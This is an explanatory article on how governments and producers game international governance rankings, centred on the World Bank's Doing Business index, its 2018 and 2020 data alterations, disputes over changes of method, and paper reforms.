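# Gaming of international governance rankings, from Doing Business to democracy indices

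## How country rankings are made and why governments care about them

An international governance ranking orders countries by the quality of their government, or of one aspect of it, such as business regulation, corruption, the rule of law or democracy. Development banks, campaign groups, think tanks and universities publish these rankings, many of them every year. In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, the political scientists Cooley and Snyder (2015) counted some 95 that the world's media mention, more than two-thirds of them founded after 2001. A ranking is based on an index, a single score that combines several indicators. The index's producer is the organisation that collects the data, computes the score and publishes it.

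Aid, investment and prestige can depend on a country's score, so governments have reason to raise it. They can improve the condition the ranking is meant to measure, or they can raise the score without changing the condition, which the literature calls gaming. Much of what researchers know about gaming comes from Doing Business, a World Bank report that ranked countries by how lightly their regulations weighed on a small or medium-sized domestic firm. The political economist André Broome dates its first ranking to 2005 and its last to 2019. The Bank discontinued the report in 2021, after it came out that staff had altered some countries' data.

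### From indicators to a rank

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) with the European Commission, divides the construction of an index into ten steps. The six relevant here are choosing indicators, collecting data on them for every country, rescaling the data, weighting the results, adding them up and ranking the countries by the total.

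Rescaling is necessary because the raw figures come in days, percentages of income and yes-or-no answers. A common method, which the European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* describes, gives the worst country 0 and the best 100 and places the rest in proportion. For the time it takes to register a firm, where fewer days are better, the formula is:

score = 100 × (longest time − country's time) ÷ (longest time − shortest time)

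Suppose registration takes 102 days in the slowest country and 2 in the fastest. A country that takes 27 days scores 75, and cutting the time to 17 days raises its score to 85. The producer then multiplies each indicator's score by its weight and adds up the results. If the index has ten equally weighted indicators, the ten points gained on registration add one point to the country's overall score.

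These calculations involve value judgements. To rescale an indicator, the producer must decide whether higher values are better or worse, which is easy for delays in registering a firm but much harder for a corporate tax rate. Weights also reflect value judgements. Cooley and Snyder cite the World Health Organization's 2000 ranking of health systems, which treated equity of access and responsiveness as equally important although France and the United States had deliberately ranked those goals differently. In a simple weighted average, a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another, so a government that wants a better total can work on whichever indicator is easiest to change.

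How far one point carries depends on the neighbours. Take five invented countries over two years:

| Country | Score, year 1 | Rank, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Change in score | Rank, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80.0 | 1 | 77.0 | −3.0 | 1 |
| B | 63.9 | 2 | 64.1 | +0.2 | 5 |
| C | 63.8 | 3 | 64.3 | +0.5 | 3 |
| D | 63.7 | 4 | 64.2 | +0.5 | 4 |
| E | 63.5 | 5 | 64.5 | +1.0 | 2 |

Country E gained one point, equivalent to cutting its registration time by ten days, and climbed from last place to second. B also improved, but fell from second place to last because the countries below it improved more. A lost three points and stayed first. A newspaper that printed only the ranks would report a large gain for E, a large drop for B and no change for A.

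Countries bunch together in real rankings too. In *The Tyranny of International Index Rankings*, Høyland, Moene and Willumsen (2009) re-estimated Doing Business and two other well-known indices with a model that treats each indicator as a noisy signal of one underlying quality. The model is x = α + βf + ε, where x is a country's result on an indicator, f its unobserved quality, β the strength of the link between them and ε the noise (a further term allows related indicators to share some of their noise). If every indicator put the countries in the same order, there would be no noise and the ranking would be exact. The more the orders differ, the less certain the ranking is. Malaysia ranked 24th of 181 countries and was aiming for the top ten, but the model put its position between 14th and 60th with 95 per cent probability. For Kyrgyzstan, whose economy minister hoped for the top twenty,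 the interval was 117th to 167th.

The width of these intervals depends on the assumption that all the indicators reflect a single underlying quality. Someone who treats the index as only a tally of rules would see less uncertainty in it. But the index's producers and governments present the rank as a sign of something larger, and read that way, it is less precise than it appears. Høyland and colleagues add that governments will pursue rank for its own sake when the indicators determine rank precisely but are only loosely linked to real performance.

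Broome found that the best and worst published Doing Business ranks of 111 countries were more than 40 places apart, and that for 35 of those countries the gap was 75 places or more. He attributes this partly to countries' coordinated efforts to climb, but also to the Bank's regular changes to its method and the difficulty of capturing changing regulations in an annual snapshot. A jump in rank alone is therefore poor evidence of either reform or gaming.

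### What the indicators record

How a government might tamper with an indicator depends on whether the indicator measures law or practice. A de jure measure records the content of laws and written procedures, such as the number of steps company law requires before a firm may open. A de facto measure records what happens in practice, such as how many days a sample of firms waited for an operating licence.

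Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared Doing Business with the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, which question the owners and managers of firms. Across countries, the correlation between the two measures of the time needed to start a business was nearly zero, according to *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), a review by outside economists for the Bank. Differences in the questions may account for some of the disagreement, since Doing Business measured the time to complete every required step and the Enterprise Surveys asked about getting an operating licence. The result still casts doubt on using the Doing Business figure to forecast how long an entrepreneur would wait.

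An expert-coded measure is a score built from country specialists' judgements on set questions, such as how freely judges rule against the government, rated from 0 to 4. A perception-based indicator measures what experts, business people or citizens believe about a condition, usually one that is hard to count, such as bribery. One example is the Corruption Perceptions Index, published by Transparency International, a Berlin-based campaign group.

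Indices do not always fit one category. Doing Business relied on lawyers, accountants and other local experts, but it asked them what a hypothetical firm would face if it obeyed every rule. The Bank's team called some of the answers de facto. Alfaro and colleagues reject that label because the answers were not based on any actual firm's experience. They also found that 22 per cent of economies had only one or two respondents on the protection of minority investors. A parliament can change a de jure score by passing a law, but to change a score based on testimony, a government has to influence the people who testify, which is easier when there are only one or two.

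### Why governments respond

Governments care about rankings partly for financial reasons. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, uses up to 20 indicators from outside producers to decide which countries qualify for its money. Companies consult governance ratings before they deal with a government, to avoid corruption and money laundering. A draft evaluation that Alfaro and colleagues cite counted 681 World Bank lending projects, worth $15.5 billion, that used Doing Business to justify the loan, to set or monitor its goals, or to inform work on the indicators. A country's score in one ranking can also affect its score in others. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, Doing Business data went into the World Economic Forum's competitiveness index and two indices of economic freedom.

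Governments also value rankings for prestige, which is harder to measure in money. In 2006 King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said that he wanted his country among the top ten in Doing Business by 2010, a goal with no meaning outside the ranking. World Bank staff had counted on this sort of reaction. In a 2005 paper, they defended giving each country a single rank by comparing it to sport: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win."

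That remark comes from *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019), which sets out to separate the effect of being ranked from other pressures on a government to reform. It proposes three channels through which rankings have this effect. In the bureaucratic channel, a low score on a narrow indicator reflects badly on the ministry or official in charge, who then wants a better score in the next edition. In the transnational channel, officials respond to what they think foreign investors believe. In the domestic-political channel, voters, business groups and opposition parties use the rank to judge the government, and leaders use it to overcome resistance to changes they already wanted.

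The evidence for the bureaucratic channel comes from comparing countries. By 2015 more than 50 governments had committees that used the Doing Business indicators to guide reform. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere, and rose 11 places on average while the others fell 13. They also gained more places per reform, about 1.03 against 0.55, which suggests that the committees chose reforms partly for their effect on rank. The two groups were similar in income, growth, type of regime and initial rank. But the committees' start dates are unknown, and a government already determined to climb the rankings is the kind that would set one up, so the committees may reflect existing ambition more than they cause reform.

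A second test is whether reform sped up once the full ranking appeared. Doshi and colleagues took four measures of the burden of starting a business (minimum capital, cost, number of procedures and number of days) in 134 countries, and compared the years from 2006 on with the years before. They controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, its previous value on the measure, and factors such as income and World Bank loans. All four burdens were lower after 2006 than these factors would predict. When they also allowed for a steady downward trend, only two measures still showed a drop in 2006, of roughly 5 per cent for cost and 2 per cent for procedures, and both drops were significant only at the 10 per cent level. They call the effects modest but argue, reasonably, that the test is a hard one, because the Bank had moved by stages from data on a website to lists of the best and worst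 performers and then to a full ranking. Another difficulty is that every country entered the "ranked" period at once, so there is no unranked group for comparison.

The experiment with investors gives cleaner evidence. Doshi and colleagues recruited 150 investment professionals in the United States, about three-quarters of them portfolio managers, and described to them an unnamed emerging economy with growth of 7 per cent, inflation of 6 per cent, unemployment of 10 per cent and income per head of $6,000. The researchers told one group nothing more, a second group that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and a third that it ranked 130th. All the participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to recommend investing there.

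Investors who saw rank 30 scored 1.13 points higher than those who saw rank 130, and the difference held up in all four statistical tests. Those who saw no rank scored 0.98 points higher than those who saw rank 130, but the evidence for this difference is somewhat weaker than the paper's text suggests. The text reports significance at the 1 per cent level in every test, yet in the accepted manuscript's table the difference shrinks to 0.59 points, with a p-value of 0.096, after controlling for the investors' backgrounds and their guesses about the country's region. There was no detectable difference between rank 30 and no rank, so the bad rank did harm while the good one added little to what investors would have assumed anyway.

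The survey measured stated intentions, not actual investments, and real investors know far more about a country than four figures and a rank. Doshi and colleagues say that they have not shown that a higher rank brings in capital. This hardly matters for the transnational channel, which requires only that officials expect investors to care, and officials say that they do. In 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that cited senior officials on the ranking, officials from half of the 26 countries committed their government to a specific target rank.

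The evidence that rankings influence governments through domestic politics is the weakest. In a separate experiment, Indian citizens who learned that China ranked high considered India's own rank more important. Doshi and colleagues otherwise rely on a case study of India, whose government made the ranking a central aim of its economic programme.

### Gaming and the four routes

A ranking may become less reliable once governments try to climb it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

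The number of days needed to register a firm is a fair guide to the burden of regulation until governments have a reason to reduce the number without reducing the burden, and a published ranking gives them one. Beck (2021), in *The demise of Doing Business*, interprets the history of that index as an example of Goodhart's law and doubts that any index can stay useful once it becomes a policy target.

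Gaming means raising or defending a score without a matching improvement in what the index is meant to measure. If a registry hires staff and firms open sooner, that is reform, even if the minister cared only about the rank. A government has gamed the index, whatever it intended, if the law now requires registration within three days but applicants still wait thirty. A government may also have a legitimate complaint, for example that the producer scored a repealed statute. Correcting that error raises the score but also makes it more accurate.

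Some complaints are harder to classify. In 2013 officials in Kyrgyzstan objected when Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, again rated the country's media "not free". Freedom House cited the closure of many Uzbek-language outlets, while the officials cited the emergence of many new online media. Both developments were real, but the two sides disagreed about how much each should count.

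How common gaming is remains open. Doshi and colleagues looked for it in several ways and found no systematic evidence. But they coded reforms from the Bank's own descriptions, and they decline to judge the quality of the reforms, so a change on paper could count as fully as a change in practice. Alfaro and colleagues, for their part, report that some countries adjusted minor technicalities to gain rank cheaply, and that in extreme cases governments put pressure on Bank staff or on outside contributors. Cooley and Snyder describe another response, in which authoritarian governments attack the organisation that rates them sooner than defend their record. Together these give four routes by which a government can game an index:

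1. It can change only the measured rule, by amending the law or procedure that the producer scores and leaving practice as it was (a paper reform).
2. It can influence the data sources, by choosing, coaching or intimidating the people who supply the producer with information.
3. It can press the producer, using money, membership or diplomatic weight to get the method or the figures changed.
4. It can discredit and replace the index, by attacking the producer's credibility and promoting a rival measure that gives a better score.

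## The World Bank's altered Doing Business data

World Bank staff changed figures for four countries late in the production of two editions of Doing Business. They raised China's score in the 2018 edition, and in the 2020 edition they raised the scores of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and lowered Azerbaijan's. The Bank dated each edition a year ahead, so the 2018 edition came out in October 2017. The fullest account is *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), written by lawyers at the American firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired in January 2021. They collected about five million documents, read the 80,000 most likely to matter and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They could not recover messages from employees' phones, because the Bank wipes a phone when its user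 leaves or upgrades.

The lawyers' job was to find out who had changed the data and why. They did not check the figures themselves; the Bank had already done so in a review it published in December 2020.

### China in the 2018 edition

From mid-2017 to April 2018, the Bank asked its member governments for more capital. Its leaders feared that at least one large contributor would cut its commitment, and China and other countries were uneasy about how the new money would change ownership shares. Jim Yong Kim, the president, and Kristalina Georgieva, the chief executive and second in command, ran the campaign. Georgieva told the lawyers that the Bank would be in "very deep trouble" if it missed its goals.

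China had objected to the index for years. Kim had once set up an independent panel to review it at the request of China and other critics, according to The Irish Times' *China quibbles with World Bank report*. From May 2017, senior Chinese officials told Kim and others that the country's rank of 78 in the previous edition did not reflect its reforms. Kim replied that the method might need updating, but urged them to make reforms that would raise the rank under the existing method. He said he gave every country that complained the same answer. Chinese officials raised the issue more often in the weeks before publication, and at a dinner on 14 October an official told Georgieva that she was responsible for making sure the report acknowledged China's reforms.

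By then Kim's office had the final rankings, which put China seven places lower, at 85th. Shanta Devarajan, the senior director of the department that produced the index, explained that China's score had improved but that countries close to it had improved more. On 16 October a manager of the index approved the report with China at 85th and authorised sending it to the printer.

The next day Kim's chief of staff and another aide met the managers and asked how China's rank could be improved. One idea was to merge its data with the data of Hong Kong or Taiwan, which the draft ranked 5th and 15th. By one manager's account, they replied that China's data were accurate and should be published as calculated. The aides told them to simulate the merger with Hong Kong anyway, and the result put China 70th. An aide then asked about adding Macao, but the team collected no data there.

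On the afternoon of 18 October Georgieva called a meeting and said she was now overseeing the matter. She ruled out the merger with Hong Kong for political reasons. One of the managers then suggested that, where the team surveyed two cities in a country, as it did in China, it could use the better city's score instead of the usual weighted average. Georgieva asked for a simulation. Devarajan reported the following day that the change would not work, because it would also raise the scores of China's competitors. He recommended publishing the real figures with a long explanation. Paul Romer, who was the Bank's chief economist at the time but took no part in these events, raises the possibility in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that staff had proposed the two-city change expecting it to fail.

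A new method would have to apply to every country, so the remaining option was to change China's own data. A manager was told that Georgieva had asked Simeon Djankov, her adviser and a founder of Doing Business, to see the report through to publication. He and a few managers looked for data points that were reasonably open to question and could be changed without affecting other countries' results. They found three, under starting a business, getting credit and paying taxes. On credit, the team had earlier declined to give full marks for a Chinese law on secured transactions (loans backed by collateral). Experts disagreed about the law's effect, so the managers could defend a higher mark, and no other country had the same law, so the change would not affect other scores.

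The managers unlocked the data tables and made the changes. China's score rose from 64.5 to 65.3, according to passages of the Bank's December 2020 review quoted in the Indian newspaper Lokmat Times. Because countries in that part of the ranking had similar scores, the increase moved China from 85th to 78th, the same rank as the year before.

Djankov wrote back "Excellent work" and told the managers to go ahead with publication. Devarajan told Georgieva that he could "live with" the solution. He recalled that she thanked him for doing his "bit for multilateralism", which he took to mean not angering China during the capital negotiations. The weekend before publication, Georgieva went to a manager's home to collect a printed copy and thanked the manager for helping to resolve the problem.

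The December 2020 review concluded that neither the index's method nor any new information justified these three changes. Justin Sandefur, an economist who had served on the outside panel that reviewed the index for the Bank, quotes this conclusion in the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal*. He also reports, and rejects, a suggestion by two former chief economists of the Bank, Nicholas Stern and Joseph Stiglitz, that the changes were ordinary judgement calls. The order of events also points to manipulation, because the managers needed a higher rank for China and then searched its file for changes that would produce one.

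### Saudi Arabia, Jordan and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition

By the autumn of 2019 Djankov was a director in the department that produced the index. Each edition listed the Top Improvers, the countries that had gained most since the last one. In the August draft, Jordan was first and Saudi Arabia second. In September Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. According to one manager, he argued that the country's economic and social troubles would make the result hard to believe. He sent an employee to Jordan to check whether its reforms were genuine, and the employee reported that the data were correct.

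At Djankov's direction, the team then set about raising Saudi Arabia's score. On 30 September it gave the country an extra point for its treatment of debts, which raised its legal rights index from 3 to 4 out of 12, and reduced the estimated time firms needed to comply with a new value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team made a matching change there, which did not affect its overall rank. Jordan lost first place, although no one had changed its data.

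Djankov said that the idea came from two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East and North Africa department, one of whom had been Kim's chief of staff in 2017. Both denied suggesting that Jordan lose its position. Machen and colleagues concluded that the changes probably served to reward Saudi Arabia, an important member that was paying the Bank for advice. They also identified personal motives. In a speech in Saudi Arabia in January 2019, Djankov had predicted that the Bank's advice would bring the country large gains in the index, and the altered data matched his prediction. He and other Bank officials were also talking to the Saudi government about hosting a revived club for reforming countries.

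Djankov intervened in the opposite direction with Azerbaijan. He suspected that its government had improperly influenced the private-sector contributors who supplied the data, which would be the second of the four routes. The team checked the data and confirmed the large majority of the reforms, but Djankov ordered it to leave out reforms on three topics. This lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed it from the Top Improvers list. He also brought forward a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The team would normally have consulted member countries and introduced the change in a later edition. The new method also lowered many other countries' scores.

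The same freedom to adjust data made the Azerbaijan case possible, though it was not gaming in the sense defined earlier, because nobody was raising or defending a score. It is also the hardest of the alterations to judge. A producer has to be able to disregard answers from contributors whom a government has coached, and Djankov maintained that leaving out the reforms was correct. But his staff had looked into whether contributors were coached and largely rejected the suspicion, and several employees thought he had a personal grudge against Azerbaijan. The team had also withheld credit from Uzbekistan in an earlier edition, but it made that decision with the Bank officials responsible for the country, whereas Djankov acted alone.

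After the Bank's December 2020 review corrected the data, Saudi Arabia was no longer the top improver and Azerbaijan moved into the top ten, as Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* reported.

### Why staff went along

Members of the team reported the alterations to management in June 2020, two months after Djankov had left the Bank. The Bank's internal auditors then interviewed 15 of the team's staff for *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020). Nine said they had been pressured, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data, and eight of the nine said they had done it. The same eight had reported the irregularities. Their testimony carries weight because they could have lost their jobs over what they admitted.

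Machen and colleagues attribute the staff's silence to fear. Managers had told junior staff that the order on China came from the top of the Bank, and the staff did not think they could refuse the president or the chief executive. In the later case, Djankov had told a team meeting that he had connections in the Bank's ethics office and would find out if anyone complained about him. Almost everyone who had worked under him described his management as intimidating. The fear was strongest among employees on short contracts, some of whom needed a renewal to stay in the United States, but permanent staff also said they had been demoted or passed over for promotion because they had resisted him.

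The lack of written rules made it harder to object. Djankov defended the treatment of Azerbaijan by citing an "Uzbekistan Protocol", an unwritten rule that let the team hold back suspect reforms. Others on the team denied that any such established rule existed. Staff also said the late change to the investor indicator broke a Bank policy against announcing and applying a new method in the same cycle, but none of them could produce it in writing.

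The auditors' figures show that it took few changes to manipulate the index, which drew on about 490,000 data points a year. Before each edition, the team circulated a draft throughout the Bank for comment. It made 112 changes after this stage across the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions, none with documented approval from the department's management. Only nine lacked an adequately documented reason, the same nine that staff later reported: three for China, two for Saudi Arabia, one for the United Arab Emirates and three for Azerbaijan.

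Five of the nine had passed through the team's standard check by three successive reviewers. This check offers little protection when the reviewers work for the person who wants the change. Eleven users, including analysts and technical support staff, could also reopen a country's data after review, and the computer system neither alerted management nor kept a record when they did.

### Paid advice to ranked countries

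Another problem, mentioned by most of the employees the lawyers interviewed, was that the Bank sold advice to the countries it ranked. Under contracts called Reimbursable Advisory Services, middle- and high-income governments paid the Bank for help with economic development, and some projects dealt with the conditions that Doing Business scored.

The Bank therefore had reason to want its clients to rise in the rankings, because the contracts brought in revenue and a better rank was evidence that the advice had worked. Members of the Doing Business team said that colleagues in the advisory service lobbied them to give credit for clients' reforms. Some of the team had also advised governments themselves. The department first barred employees from scoring a country on the indicators they had advised it about, and later stopped the team from advising governments. Several of them told the lawyers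 that conflicts of interest had been impossible to avoid even under the first rule.

After the 2018 edition, the Bank's leaders and Chinese officials set up advisory projects to improve China's results. Two editions later, China had risen from 78th (85th when corrected) to 31st, and in an April 2020 brief the World Bank credited its own technical assistance. The December 2020 review of data changes in five editions found irregular changes to China's data only in the 2018 edition, so there is no evidence that the Bank gave China this later rise in return for its business. But the Bank had sold the advice, awarded the rank and announced the success, and outsiders had no independent way to check.

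Machen and colleagues warn that such contracts can look like a pay-to-play scheme, but do not report any agreement to exchange money for a rank. Alfaro and colleagues called the arrangement "an apparent conflict of interest", as Bloomberg (2021) reported, and recommended that the Bank end it.

### Denials and decisions

The lawyers found no evidence that Kim directly ordered anyone to make illegitimate changes to China's data. Kim told them his aides might have mistaken his wish to be informed about China's rank for an instruction to improve it, but that they were unlikely to have acted on their own. For the 2020 edition, the lawyers found no sign that the president's office or any member of the Bank's board was involved. Sandefur considers this part of the inquiry thin. The lawyers wrote less than a page on the Saudi case and never mentioned David Malpass, who was president when the 2020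 edition came out. Sandefur asks whether they interviewed him.

Machen and colleagues also state in a footnote that their review does not imply inappropriate conduct by Chinese or other government officials, whose interest in their countries' ranks was often "keen and legitimate". China was a large shareholder whose support the Bank wanted, and its officials complained persistently, but nothing in the findings shows them asking for false data or threatening to withhold money. The Bank's leaders turned the complaints into pressure on staff. A country with enough influence may therefore gain from the third route, pressing the producer, without doing anything improper, because the producer anticipates what would please the country.

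Georgieva, who had become head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) in October 2019, wrote on the day the Bank released the findings that she disagreed "fundamentally" with those about her (Georgieva, 2021, *Statement by IMF Managing Director Kristalina Georgieva on the Report on Investigation*). She denied having asked Djankov to get involved, and she told IMF staff that she had asked people to check the data repeatedly but never to change them. Devarajan publicly supported her, writing that her instruction had been to verify China's numbers and make sure the country received credit for its reforms, without compromising the integrity of the index.

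Sandefur, who knows Devarajan and believes him, points out that these denials don't contradict the lawyers' claims. The lawyers claimed that Georgieva singled out China after the report was finished, had staff test alternatives, and let the report go ahead only once one of them produced a better rank. She could have done all this without telling anyone to falsify data, which the lawyers never accused her of doing.

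Djankov said that he had played no part in revising the 2018 edition, did not remember the email approving the changes, and had been in London for most of the period. Emails and the Bank's door records contradicted him, and the lawyers did not believe him. They also rejected his claim that a manager had decided to leave out Azerbaijan's reforms. He admitted ordering the new investor method and conceded that he might have introduced it too early, but insisted that it made the report more accurate. The Bank's managers told the auditors that the change was technically sound.

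After discussing the matter at eight meetings, the IMF's executive board announced on 11 October 2021 that the information before it "did not conclusively demonstrate" that Georgieva played an improper role, and it reaffirmed its full confidence in her (MercoPress, *IMF Board reaffirms full confidence in Managing Director Georgieva Kristalina*, 2021). The decision did not affect the Bank's corrections to the data. The United States, the IMF's largest shareholder, said it would follow the remaining inquiry closely.

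That inquiry was the same lawyers' second investigation and looked into possible misconduct by Bank staff. *IMF board confident about leader despite data-rigging claims* (Crutsinger and Kurtenbach, 2021) reported that it was still going on when the board announced its decision. Its results were to go to the Bank's human resources department, and the Bank does not appear to have published them.

### Chile, India and changes of method

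A producer can also move a country's rank without altering any data, by changing which indicators it counts. An earlier dispute over such changes began in January 2018, ten weeks after the Bank published the altered 2018 edition. Romer told the Wall Street Journal that he could not defend "the integrity" of the Bank's process for changing the index's method, and he apologised to Chile. Chile's rank had moved between 25th and 57th since 2006. It fell whenever the socialist Michelle Bachelet was president and rose under the conservative Sebastián Piñera, according to the Oakland Institute's repost of the interview, *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced Its Own Competitiveness Rankings*.

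Georgieva wrote to Chile's finance minister that the Bank's management did not share Romer's view. Within days Romer retracted his suggestion of political bias and wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulated numbers in any Bank report. He resigned on 24 January.

Anyone could test whether changes in method had moved Chile's rank by recalculating it with the same indicators throughout. Sandefur and Wadhwa did this for 2006 to 2018 in *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, also keeping the set of countries fixed, and Chile's rise and fall disappeared. In *Doing Business — Updated 1-16* (2018), Romer used only the variables available in all five editions from 2014 to 2018. Chile fell 5 places on his measure, compared with 21 to 23 places in the published rankings. He cautioned that the choice of variables also affects the result. Between the last two editions, when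 the published method did not change, Chile rose on the published measure but fell on his.

Augusto Lopez-Claros, who had run Doing Business until 2017, denied that anyone had targeted Chile. In a reply reproduced in Mother Jones' *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (2018), he accepted that new methods explained part of the decline but attributed the rest to reforms by Chile's neighbours. Over four editions, Chile had introduced two reforms, Colombia six and Mexico eight. He added that the Bank had been negotiating with Bachelet's government to open a research centre in Santiago, so it would have had little reason to sabotage Chile's rank at that time.

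Sandefur and Wadhwa also doubted that there was a plot, and they noted that the published and recalculated ranks differed much less for most countries than for Chile. They objected that the team could see how a new method would affect each country before adopting it. Their concern proved justified the following year, when Djankov brought forward the change to the investor indicator once he knew that it would hurt Azerbaijan.

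Sandefur and Wadhwa then turned to India, whose published rank had jumped from 130th to 100th in the 2018 edition. In the Center for Global Development's *A Change in World Bank Methodology (Not Reform) Explains India's Rise* (2018), they kept all the indicators but joined the old and new versions of each score. For example, when the Bank changed its measure of access to credit in 2014, it published India's score as 81.25 under the old method and 65 under the new. They multiplied all India's later credit scores by 81.25 ÷ 65, or 1.25, so that the change of method caused no break. The technique is rough, because any new score above 80 would come out at more than 100. They first calculated that India had risen 7 places, then corrected this to 5 after a reader found a coding error.

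In the title of their post, they attributed the difference between 5 places and 30 to the change of method, but their analysis supports a weaker conclusion. India's overall scores were much the same in the official and adjusted series. The gap appeared only when they converted scores into ranks, and they thought adding new countries mattered more than the new methods. Devarajan replied on the World Bank's blog that the index had added only one country in four years, Somalia, which ranked last. Adding a country at the bottom does not change the ranks of those above it. He attributed India's rise to its reforms, including eight in a single year.

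The India recalculation is therefore good evidence that the 30-place jump was fragile, but it does little to explain the cause. The case is stronger for Chile because two separate calculations with fixed indicators removed most of the movement. Devarajan also said that the Bank discouraged comparisons between editions with different methods. That was sound advice, but the Bank had announced the 2018 result under a headline saying that India "Jumps Doing Business Rankings". External auditors who examined the index for the World Bank in 2018 suggested that it publish a second, stable set of indicators under another name so that readers could compare years.

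## Reforms made for the Doing Business rank in Russia, India and Rwanda

Governments could also raise their Doing Business rank without help from the Bank's staff, by changing the rules that the index scored. The Bank wanted this, because it assumed that better rules would make it easier for firms to operate. Russia, India and Rwanda ran official campaigns to climb the ranking, and each gained at least 29 places in ten years. There is much less evidence that firms there noticed a difference.

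### What the index scored

*Doing business in a deals world* (Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, 2019) describes the hypothetical, rule-abiding firm on which the Doing Business scores were based as a private, domestically owned limited company with 10 to 50 employees in the country's largest city. The World Bank added a second city in a few very populous countries, so India's score came from Delhi and Mumbai.

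The details of the imaginary firm varied by topic. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, which studied the use of the index in ten countries for the Bank's board, noted that the firm in the section on starting a business did not trade abroad. It would therefore never face the customs procedures that the index scored elsewhere. It also had five partners, which ruled it out of the scenario on minority investors. No single firm could have faced all the situations that the total score combined.

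These assumptions made countries easier to compare, but governments could also see from them exactly which procedures counted. *Do Business-Friendly Reforms Boost GDP?* (Whelan and Adhikari 2021) reproduces the scale for getting an electricity connection from the 2017 edition of Doing Business. A country scored 100 for three procedures and 0 for nine, with proportional scores in between, so a government could gain about 17 points on this measure by removing a single procedure.

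Suppose a utility merges two forms, so that getting an electricity connection takes five steps instead of six. The score for procedures rises from 50 to about 67. That score was one of four components of the electricity score, and electricity was one of ten areas in the index, so the overall score rises by about 0.4 points. Whelan and Adhikari calculate that a five-point fall would have moved China, then in the middle of the table, down 27 places. At that rate, merging the two forms would raise a country about two places, even if the connection takes as long and costs as much as before.

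The average Doing Business score of the 165 countries in Whelan and Adhikari's data rose from 54 in 2006 to 62 in 2017, so a government that made no reforms could expect its rank to fall. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group, the index often gave credit when a government issued a law or regulation, before officials had put it into effect.

The Bank gave governments reform memorandums, which listed changes that would raise their scores. The evaluators read ten of them and found useful, practical advice, but the recommendations rarely drew on anything besides Doing Business. Several offered foreign examples as models that did not suit the country's stage of development or administrative capacity. This can encourage isomorphic mimicry, the copying of an institution's outward form without its function.

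### Legal times and the times firms reported

If the written rules governed what happened to firms, firms would wait longer in countries with longer legal delays. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2010), in *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, tested this in more than 100 countries. They used three measures that were similar in Doing Business and the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys: the time to get an operating permit, get a construction permit and import goods. The surveys were large enough to show differences between firms as well as an average. They covered 150 to 360 firms in smaller economies and 1,200 to 1,800 in larger ones, according to LIRNEasia's *How Business is Done in the Developing World* (2015).

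Firms generally reported much shorter times than the law implied. The median legal time for a construction permit was 210 days, while firms reported an average of 59. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett returned to the comparison in a 2015 article, *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, for which LIRNEasia gives medians of 177 and 30 days. They concluded that the legal time "does not summarize even modestly well" what firms experience.

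Firms in the same country also reported very different times. Doing Business put the time to start a business in Ecuador at 65 days. Among 265 Ecuadorian firms that had obtained an operating licence, the wait was one day at the 10th percentile and 60 days at the 90th, so a single national figure, even an accurate one, would have been of little use to an entrepreneur there.

Differences in waiting times between countries were just as hard to predict from the law. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett compared a country whose legal time for a construction permit was 77 days with one where it was 601. For a fast firm, at the 25th percentile, the predicted wait was only 2.7 days longer in the second country. For a slow firm, at the 90th percentile, it was 130 days longer, and all of that increase came at the lower end of the range of legal times.

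The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found a correlation between legal and reported times of 0.23 for construction permits and 0.10 for electricity connections, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlations for trade were somewhat higher, at 0.42 for imports and 0.35 for exports after a change of method. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that firms' answers in Africa were "virtually uncorrelated" with the legal measures, and that the gap widened as the formal burden grew.

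Pritchett's explanation is that firms in many countries work by deals. What happens to a firm depends partly on the rules, but also on whom its owner knows, what it pays and whether it hires a fixer. In *Deals versus Rules*, an essay on this research, Pritchett compares business regulation to the weather. In January, Minneapolis is 43 degrees Fahrenheit colder than Phoenix, but a survey of the temperatures people were feeling would find little difference on average, because most people in Minneapolis would be in heated buildings. Those caught outside would be very cold. Similarly, the right connections protect a firm from harsh regulations.

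Some of the gap may have more ordinary causes. The surveys record waits only for firms that obtained a permit, not for those that gave up or built without one. Firms also put up many kinds of buildings, while Doing Business measured one standard project. In countries with more than one survey, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett found that when the legal time fell, the time firms reported was as likely to rise as to fall. The differences in coverage explain less of this finding, because they would be much the same from one survey to the next. The finding is therefore the most direct evidence that many of the reforms were paper reforms, though the firms in each round were not necessarily the same ones.

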